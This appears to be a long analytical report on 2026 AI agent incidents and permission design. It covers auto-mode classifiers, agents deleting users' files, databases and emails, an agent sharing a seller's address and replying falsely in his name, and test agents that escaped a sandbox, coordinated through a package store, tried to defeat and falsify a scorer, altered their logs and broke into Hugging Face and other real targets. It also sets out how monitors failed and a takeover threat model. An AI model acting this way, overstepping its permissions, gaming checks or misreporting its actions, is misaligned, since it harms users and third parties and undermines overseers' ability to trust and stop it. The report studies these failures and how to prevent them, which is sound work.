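Doing more work seems unlikely to have this effect on its own for the average user. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If dangerous attempts also rose by 25%, 1,000 attempts would become 1,250. Auto mode would let through about 138 of these, while people would have let through 864 of the original 1,000.

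Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. That is more than 7.8, but a longer time between interruptions does not necessarily mean more dangerous attempts. An agent that does the same job with a ninth of the interruptions has no more opportunities to do harm, unless the interruptions kept it on course.

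Some users let agents work much more. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A user who went from one four-hour session a day to four eight-hour sessions would have eight times as many agent hours. If the rate of dangerous attempts per hour stayed constant, slightly more of them would get through than before. The user would also get far more work done, so the harm per task could still be much lower. But someone whose data the agent leaked would care about the total harm.

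Errors that cause further errors could raise the number of attempts even if the workload stays the same. In the model by Yan and colleagues, raising n from 0.5 to about 0.94 would multiply incidents nearly eightfold. A classifier that blocks some early errors should keep n lower, but it does not review edits within the project, where many mistakes begin.

Judging by Anthropic's own records, long sessions can produce very large errors. In one session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode's classifier caught the commands before they ran, but one miss on that scale could outweigh many small errors that it prevented. The ratio of 7.8 does not reflect this because it weights every command equally.

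Anthropic has not published how many dangerous actions agents attempt per hour and per task in each mode. It could estimate this by having the classifier judge actions in manual sessions without blocking them. Until it publishes such an estimate, the case for auto mode is strong for people who had been approving prompts with little review and did not greatly expand their agents' work. The case is weak for careful reviewers, for whom Anthropic said in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards.

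Some customers already make this distinction. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer also goes back to reviewing Claude's work when it affects other teams. A manager at the health technology company Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

### Safety and sales

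Anthropic had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to make auto mode the default. Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts turned off, and by June 2026 nearly half of active terminal users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, for example by approving every Python program. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

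These figures show that manual approval protected people less than it appeared to. They support offering auto mode more strongly than they support making it the default. Users who had chosen to skip prompts mostly kept that setting, though Claude Code asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. The new default mainly affected people who had never chosen a mode, including some who read every prompt. It improved safety for people who had kept manual approval but added broad approval rules, because auto mode suspends those rules and sends the commands to the classifier.

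The commercial benefit is easier to see. Customers get more from an agent they can leave alone, and Anthropic says auto mode makes models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, more practical to run for hours. The 25% increase in pull requests may overstate the benefit, since teams that adopted auto mode early may already have been more productive, and the number of pull requests does not measure their quality. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's computing costs. It may have done this to make customers safer or to make the product more attractive, and it is unclear from the decision alone which motive mattered more.

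Competition probably mattered too. OpenAI already offered Auto-review in July, so programmers who were tired of prompts could switch to OpenAI. But the first two premises did not obviously lead to more danger here, because the approval step that Anthropic removed caught so little. The company had a commercial reason to look for a better safeguard, and the evidence suggests it found one for routine programming.

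Extending auto mode to other Claude apps is harder to justify on the published evidence. Anthropic states that the figures in its August announcement apply specifically to Claude Code, though it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products. Mistakes in correspondence are harder to undo than mistakes in code, so a good record in programming may be as poor a guide to performance in correspondence as Waymo's record on city streets was to performance on freeways.

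Responsibility has also become less clear. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, as saying that AI now approves actions as well as taking them, while most companies' governance documents still name a human as the approver. If a classifier allows an agent to delete customer data, the person named in such a document would be held responsible for a command they never saw.

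Anthropic has been more cautious with Claude Duet, an assistant for professionals and small businesses that it introduced in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* describes Duet as part of a race with OpenAI and Meta to build agents that complete work on their own. The classifier that protects Claude Code also checks Duet's actions, according to Inc. Russia, but a person must still approve each message, payment, signature and deletion. Duet cannot trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user agrees.

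## Agents with access to live accounts and databases

Claude Duet asks a person for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment or deletes anything, but other agents in use in 2026 could write to strangers or empty a live database without asking. In several accidents that year, users had granted a permission that allowed more than they realised.

### OpenClaw in an inbox and a gym

OpenClaw is open-source software for running an AI agent on one's own computer. In late February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, gave it access to her main Gmail account after it had worked properly on a test email account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and did not stop when she told it to, according to 24 Kanal's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* records only an attempt to delete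 them, so she may have lost fewer emails than 24 Kanal's account suggests.

Yue had started small, as defenders of gradual deployment recommend. But a test account contains nothing its owner would miss, and the agent's good behaviour there was a poor guide to what it would do in a real inbox. Her order to stop could work only if the model that was making the mistake obeyed it. Shutting down the program or cutting off its access to Gmail would have worked whatever the model did. OpenClaw's developer cannot withdraw a permission from all users, as Anthropic can with auto mode, because they run their own copies.

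Anadolu reports that an Australian man used an OpenClaw agent to get into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. Nobody had given it permission to cancel other people's bookings, but a weakness in the gym's software let it do so. A list of the permissions a user has granted can therefore understate what an agent can do. The loss was small, but it fell on someone who had never chosen the agent, and market forces protect such people least.

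OpenClaw's popularity may have led larger companies to offer similar agents sooner, or it may simply have come at the same time. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, about seven months after Yue's accident, and Anthropic introduced Duet in October, but this order of events is weak evidence of influence. According to the index by Staufer and colleagues, browser agents with high levels of autonomy were already on the market at the end of 2025, so larger companies were heading in this direction anyway.

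### Deleted files and databases in Codex

In July 2026, several programmers lost data while using OpenAI's Codex with a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, had chosen Ultra mode, in which the agent coordinates several sub-agents. During a clean-up task, one sub-agent mishandled "$HOME", shorthand for the folder that holds a user's personal files, and issued a command to delete the whole folder. By the time Shumer stopped it, most of his files were gone.

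Three days later, the developer Bruno Lemos asked for sample data to test his software. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up command. The project's test settings contained the address of his live database, so the command emptied its table of users. Hyrax (2026) notes that the database belonged to a side project, which limited the damage. A third developer, Joey Kudish, had backups, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* mentions two developers whose losses were irreversible.

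Shumer and Lemos had both used Full Access mode. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, said the file deletions most commonly happened in this mode, with no sandbox and no second model reviewing commands. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), he explained that the model tried to make $HOME point to a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) finds that none of the reported deletions happened with the sandbox or approval prompts turned on. How much this proves depends on how often people use those protections. If half of all Codex sessions had them and they made no difference, the chance that five independent deletions would all happen in unprotected sessions would be about 3%. If only one session in ten had them, the chance would be 59%. Even so, the sandbox should help, because it can confine the agent to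 the project's folder and it blocks network access by default (Vaughan, 2026, *The Nine-Second Database Deletion*). An agent inside it should therefore not be able to reach a remote database like the one Lemos lost.

OpenAI already knew of a similar accident inside the company. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests published the day before Shumer's accident, describes how a user let Sol delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI also found that Sol was more likely than the previous model, GPT-5.5, to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though it still did so rarely.

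OpenAI had given earlier models extra prompts to make them careful with users' data. It dropped those prompts for GPT-5.6 and relied on training instead, partly to make the model more autonomous. In a deliberately difficult test, Sol scored 0.83 for not overwriting users' work, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. When the test also required a correct solution, both scored 0.44. These scores don't show whether dropping the prompts contributed to the July deletions, which came from mistakes about what the agent was deleting.

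This case does not fit premise 4 well, because OpenAI had already found the danger through internal use. It released the model anyway and advised users to supervise long coding sessions. But a failure that is rare in any one session can still happen often once many people use the product.

After the deletions, Sottiaux promised to update the developer message (standing instructions to the model), guide more users towards safer modes and add safeguards to the software around the model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by late August, Codex checked the target of any deletion command before running it, and OpenAI had removed a way for users to turn on Full Access by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion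 Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told the model not to reuse system variables such as $HOME and gave it further safety training.

### Muse and the meaning of "always"

Meta released its AI agent Muse in the United States on September 22, 2026. Four days later, Muse arranged the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, without his knowledge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation, Muse agreed a price with a buyer and sent him Robb's address. The buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, wrote that he was outside, and received the reply "yep I'm here!", although Robb was not at home. The buyer waited about 20 minutes, left, and gave Robb a negative rating.

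Robb first said he had never allowed Muse to share his address. After reviewing the records with Meta, he added that Muse had asked whether to allow messages to buyers once or always, and he had chosen "Allow Always". According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, the messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered. He had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer.

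Mint reports that the accepted offer was $600, but the screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* show a listing at CA$15. The $600 figure is probably wrong, since Robb complained that the offer was too low and Mint mentions an error in how the price appeared.

Little money was at stake, but a stranger now had Robb's address, and Robb could not undo that. The buyer also wasted an evening because he thought he was talking to Robb. The two later sorted out the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back to buy something else.

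The accident shows how much a permission to send messages can include. Muse used it to negotiate a price, reveal where Robb lived and make a false statement in his name. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* distinguishes permission for a task from approval of each action within it. Robb had given permission for the task but thought he would still approve each action. Meta found no breach of its privacy controls and promised to make the permission prompt clearer. Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and Muse agreed, but this rule was only an instruction to the agent. He also suggested labelling automatic replies as sent by Muse, which would help buyers even if sellers kept granting the same permission.

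Standing approvals caused a different problem in Claude Code. When users approved a command for reuse, the agent could save it in a settings file, including any password or access key it contained. Some users then published these files along with their code, without knowing that they were exposing secrets. The AI Incident Database reports that researchers found 31,088 distinct secrets in such files on GitHub, of which 5,343 still worked.

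### Banks allow reading and block payments

In October 2026, several large American banks announced restrictions on outside agents. Some customers had given agents their usernames and passwords, which let an agent do anything the customer could do. The bank's systems could not tell the two apart, and there was no separate record of the agent's actions, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains. It describes these policies at four institutions:

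| Institution | Reading account data | Moving money |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Allowed through approved data services | Blocked |
| Citigroup | Limited access through approved data services | Blocked |
| Charles Schwab | Controlled connections in development | Blocked |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed | Allowed at the customer's own risk |

Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, although it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Bank of America restricted them too, and its chief executive wanted a human to authorise any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

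At JPMorgan and Citi, agents could still read account data but could not move money. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a similar division, with tighter control over actions that are hard to reverse. An agent may still leak what it reads, and withdrawing access may come too late to protect data it has already copied. The AI Incident Database lists a report that Instinct, an AI personal assistant, retained a user's emails and summarised them after the user had disconnected it from Google.

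The banks acted before any confirmed customer loss. Some agents had reportedly tried to do things their users had not requested, but this comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. Schwab was blocking Muse and other agents only 10 to 20 times a week. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, says in Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* that "it's not many", because few people use agents that way in their financial lives. The National Law Review says the launch of Muse apparently triggered the restrictions, so they were mainly a precaution against what agents might do as more people used them.

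Banks also had a commercial reason to limit agents to read-only access. An agent that could move money could shift a customer's idle cash to whichever account paid the most interest. On $10,000, a typical current account paying 0.1% earns $10 a year, while alternatives paying 3.3% to 5% earn $330 to $500. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Read-only access protects customers from unwanted transfers and banks from losing deposits, so it is unclear from the policy alone which mattered more to the banks.

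What agents can do therefore depends on other businesses as well as on competition among agent developers. Meta can let Muse make payments, but a bank, shop or airline can still refuse them. Amazon has blocked Muse from its site, and Delta has also blocked agents. Because these companies did not make the agents and may lose business to them, they have a reason for caution that an agent's developer lacks, but also a reason to block agents that would be safe and useful.

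The new terms at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo instead treat an agent's transactions as authorised by the customer who gave it access. This may make customers more careful, but it gives developers, who could do the most to prevent mistakes, no new reason to do so.

### Fixes that relied on words

Many of these fixes left the permission in place and changed the wording around it. Meta promised a clearer prompt, OpenAI revised its instructions to the model, and Robb gave Muse a new rule. A clearer prompt could have helped Robb, who misunderstood what he was allowing, but it does less against approval fatigue.

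An agent may also break an instruction while trying to follow it. In September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to repair copies of some software and leave the originals alone. One folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent followed the links while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The developer had no remote backup, and the agent had also destroyed the stored versions that could have restored the files. Stronger wording would probably not have helped, because the agent did not recognise the files as the ones it had to protect.

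A software check does not depend on the model being right. OpenAI's check on deletion targets could have stopped the loss of Shumer's files, because a program can compare the folder in a command with the folders the agent is allowed to delete. It might not have saved Lemos's database, because that command emptied a table and deleted no files. Someone has to anticipate each kind of damage before a program can check for it.

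Removing a permission protects against more kinds of mistake. If an agent cannot connect to a live database, no misread variable, wrong address or attacker's instruction can make it empty that database. But the agent cannot repair the database either, which may be what the customer is paying for. Closing the route to accidental Full Access was a partial removal, since it affected only people who had not meant to grant that permission. The banks, which do not depend on selling those agents, made the broadest removals. Premise 1 would predict this pattern, but there are few cases, and the banks also had deposits to protect.

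### The same mistakes elsewhere

Codex users had reported similar losses before Sol existed. In March 2026, a user in Australia found that Codex, running GPT-5.4 with Full Access, had deleted files from his desktop and several project folders, according to *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026). Others reported the same problem in the original forum thread, where one user asked OpenAI to confine the agent to the project folder by default and require confirmation before large deletions. OpenAI did not add its check on deletion targets until about five months after the March report. The earlier deletions may have had a different technical cause, but they showed that a mistake in Full Access mode could affect files far outside the project.

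Similar mistakes occurred with Anthropic's models. On July 28, fifteen days after Lemos lost his data, an agent running Claude Opus 5 reset another developer's live database. It had given a command the address of the live database instead of a disposable one, and the command dropped all 22 tables. The developer had granted access to the live system and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case in which a conflict between variables led Claude to wipe a home folder, much as Sol had.

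These repeats suggest that accidents at one company did not reliably make another company's customers safer. Switching suppliers also protects customers less when a rival's agent could make the same mistake. Shumer said he had moved to a competing product after losing his files, according to Hyrax. Users can reduce the risk by keeping backups out of the agent's reach and giving it a test database with its own password. These precautions are old advice in software development, and the accidents mostly hurt people who had not followed it.

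It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's fix worked. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, a GitHub user named lasertiger reports that Codex, running a later model, GPT-6 Sol, wrecked a server it was told to reboot, at a cost of more than $10,000. This is one person's account of a different failure, so it doesn't show that the $HOME mistake returned, but it suggests that fixing one cause of destructive actions leaves others in place.

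### How common such accidents are

We can't calculate a failure rate from these stories because they don't include the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare after investigating "a handful" of reports, but a company learns only of the losses that users notice and report. For example, if five people reported deletions in a million Codex sessions, the reported rate would be one in 200,000. If only one in a hundred affected users reported the loss, the true rate would be one in 2,000.

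Publicity can make these accidents look more or less common than they are. Shumer runs an AI company and Robb reviews technology, so news of their accidents reached far more people than news of a stranger's would have. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) comes from a monitor that classifies incidents from press articles, and METR's catalogue of agent incidents also contains only cases that someone noticed. Victims may also have reasons to keep quiet. When the developer who lost 48,218 files described the accident on Reddit, many people mocked him for having no remote backup, and the post later disappeared. A business that had lost customers' records would have more to fear from publicity.

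A cluster of reports after a launch may also reflect heavier use or closer attention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described Sol's growth as "insane" on July 14, the week of the deletions. Accidents could therefore have increased even if the agent was no more dangerous. OpenAI's own comparison of Sol with GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the newer model overstepped more often, because OpenAI gave both models the same tasks.

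## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

Developers test models before release partly so that the first dangerous mistakes happen where they can do no harm. In July 2026, agents escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No customer had given the agents a new permission. OpenAI had started a very large number of agents with some of its usual safeguards turned off, and most of the agents that attacked ran on an unusually persistent model.

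OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident, and three outside researchers have published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

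### The test and the earlier warnings

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI runs such tests without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wants to know a model's full capabilities before deciding which safeguards the model needs.

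About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the Codex deletions. The research model was similar in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, without direct access to the internet. But the agents all installed software packages from the same internal store, Artifactory, where they could notice one another and, as it turned out, leave messages.

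This had been happening for two months.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory during training; some used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–7 | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | Rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing |
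| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again and started new message boards | Did not detect it |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| July 19–20 | Broke into OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test and connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how significant it was. The staff who investigated the June alert had seen that agents were using Artifactory to communicate.

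### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked other agents for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started never joined. Those that did were usually stuck. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part if OpenAI had allowed them to reason for longer.

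The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have submitted it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI had not included.

One agent handed its notes to another that had a much larger budget for the same task, and the second agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Some worked on swapping the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones, while others tried to interfere with the scoring or falsify the records of what they had done. Several risked their own chance of passing so that the others would learn something.

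On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. Early the next morning, it obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's servers. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had been involved in the attack, but the share soon rose above 90%. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within 13 hours they had gained high-level control over several clusters of machines. In all, about 700 agents took part, running code on 41 servers and downloading four private collections of source code.

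Many of the agents recognised that this was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone. But agents sometimes listened to one another's objections. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

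### How it stopped and what OpenAI changed

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data.

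OpenAI discovered its part in the breach because of a different attack. On July 19, agents that had broken into OpenAI's own systems set off an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the test less than six hours later. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21.

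OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment and put several independent barriers between high-risk tests and the internet. It is also extending its AI monitors, which read models' reasoning and had mainly covered its internal coding agents, to training and testing. The most serious alerts reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It stopped using the research model on July 25, and on August 7 it paused internal work on Astra, a model then in development, wherever that work did not meet its new security requirements, according to Anadolu.

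OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the monitor's designers had the advantage of already knowing what the incident looked like. OpenAI did have an alert on June 27, and the staff who investigated it let the test continue. The rule about pausing after 30 minutes may therefore matter more than a better monitor.

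### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could defeat it. They had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

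OpenAI's account focuses more on the agents looking for solutions to steal. Both accounts describe cheating, but the difference matters for safety because an agent seeking only an answer has no reason to go further once it has one. These agents could already calculate the answers, and went on to attack another company to make their cheating look legitimate.

For the same reason, some agents tampered with evidence. They developed a way to make their records show a different command from the one that had run, and about 7% of the transcripts contain such false entries. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people, but people investigating an incident depend on the same kind of record. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and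 monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, so both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use other records.

Their investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential information. The investigators say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also acknowledge that, in some drafting and redaction decisions, they considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate.

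The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The main events are still well supported, because the agents' messages, OpenAI's investigation and Hugging Face's findings agree on them, but the percentages about motive are much less certain.

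### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three organisations, and the company later found a fourth case, from January. In all four, Claude was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

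In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. The company changed its view after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless about possible harm. Its pre-release tests had not revealed how serious this was.

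The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended the test within an hour of its security alert and found no resulting harm.

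| Test | Internet access | Cooperation between agents | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got around it | About 1,200 on one message board | Aimed mainly at the automated scorer |
| Anthropic, four cases | Open by mistake | None | None found |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Some agents reused what others had left online | Aimed at real people |

Two other developers have had such incidents. Anadolu reported that a Meta model breached another company's systems during a test by the firm Irregular, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

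The frequency varies widely with the test. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. The two organisations counted different things, but the gap shows that a single failure rate would mean little. Even within AISI's test, the rate differed by model, with unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with Sol.

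In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR tries to compare such cases by severity. Before the Hugging Face breach, it listed 44 cases in which agents had clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from agents that stay within their task to agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. An AI model then ranks the cases within each tier.

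Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in these cases disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. The agents in the Hugging Face breach went further and falsified some of their records, though only in small tests.

Like the reports of deleted files, the 44 cases cannot show how often agents fail, and their selection is uneven. METR chose 18 of them from more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its own tests because they were interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, and three come from OpenAI. The difference probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes, and a company that published nothing could have no cases in the selection.

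### Non-linear risk or a badly sealed test

Critics of gradual deployment could cite the breach as an example of non-linear risk. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way into another company. If the agents are isolated, only those that find a way in can attack, but if they can communicate, one agent's discovery lets all of them attack.

| Agents | Expected attackers if isolated | Expected attackers if in contact |
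|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 95 |

Increasing the number of agents tenfold increases the number of attackers tenfold if the agents are isolated and about a hundredfold if they are in contact. The real agents behaved much like those in the last column. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined it. They also built on one another's discoveries, so one success led to others, as in the Hawkes model.

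But the table supports the opposing view just as well. With 1,000 agents, effective isolation reduces the expected number of attackers from 95 to 0.1. The risk grew disproportionately because a barrier had failed, and keeping test programs apart is an ordinary security measure. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents.

It is less clear whether ordinary security would have been enough. OpenAI blocked direct internet access, and in early July it fixed the weaknesses it had found in Artifactory, but agents then got out through another weakness that nobody had known about. A test with no outside connection would have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to supply every software package in advance. Stopping the test after the June alert would have been the simplest measure and would have needed no new technology.

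Isolation also does not explain why the agents attacked anyone. Agents attacked real targets when OpenAI had blocked the internet, when Anthropic had left it open by accident and when AISI had opened it deliberately. But all these agents had been set a hacking task, and their developers' usual filters were off, so the incidents are much weaker evidence about how an agent that books flights or edits code would behave.

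OpenAI combined many agents with a persistent model and weaker safeguards, so the breach cannot show how much each change contributed. The safeguards probably mattered a lot. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and software that its customers' agents use could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI is also extending monitors that read a model's reasoning, but Anthropic found that its own new monitors of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Auto mode's classifier, which does not read the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic tested it on.

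Newer models may behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but 30% would still be far too high if the model's own judgement were the only protection.

The first two premises, about profit and competition, explain less of this case. OpenAI was not selling the research model, and the test was part of its safety work. Commercial pressure may still have contributed indirectly. OpenAI considers persistence crucial for complex work, and it found that persistent agents turned to more forbidden methods the longer they worked.

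### Halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has personally given a much more alarming interpretation. Six months before the breach, the cheating that researchers knew of involved single agents altering tests or looking up answers. She thinks the breach was more than halfway from that behavior to a full AI takeover, which would begin inside an AI company. After another jump of similar size, agents might try to keep a hidden group of copies running there, and she expects them to be capable of this within six months. The group could then weaken the company's monitoring and influence later models. She does not predict a takeover in that time.

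An event on July 19 supports part of her argument. Agents running a different model regained administrator rights with keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and nobody at OpenAI noticed that access had passed from one group to the other. However, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found no plan to stay hidden from people or to survive a shutdown. The attack also faded once the coordinators' runs ended. "Halfway" is a judgement, since nobody can measure the distance, and the next jump might be harder than the last.

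John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that such incidents show an alignment problem, in which a system pursues the goal it was given in a way its operator did not intend. He does not consider them evidence of "rogue AI", and he is suspicious of how companies present them, since stories about powerful models can attract investors and influence regulation. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt.

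The stunt theory is hard to reconcile with the order of events, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. AISI, which has no models to sell, then reported similar behaviour. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Anadolu that the incidents had become too common to dismiss. Thickstun's more careful point still holds, because an agent can do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, and the breach is not evidence that agents seek power for its own sake. He and Cotra disagree more about what will follow than about what happened. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, places the incidents at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale that runs from 0 to 4.

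### An early failure that people survived

Defenders of gradual deployment want early failures to be survivable, and this one was. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, Hugging Face regained control of its systems, and both companies used what they learned to improve their defences. But the outcome depended partly on the agents' goal. They were looking for information about a test, and one decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines while it continued to use stolen access. Agents with the same access and a goal that required destroying data could have done far more harm.

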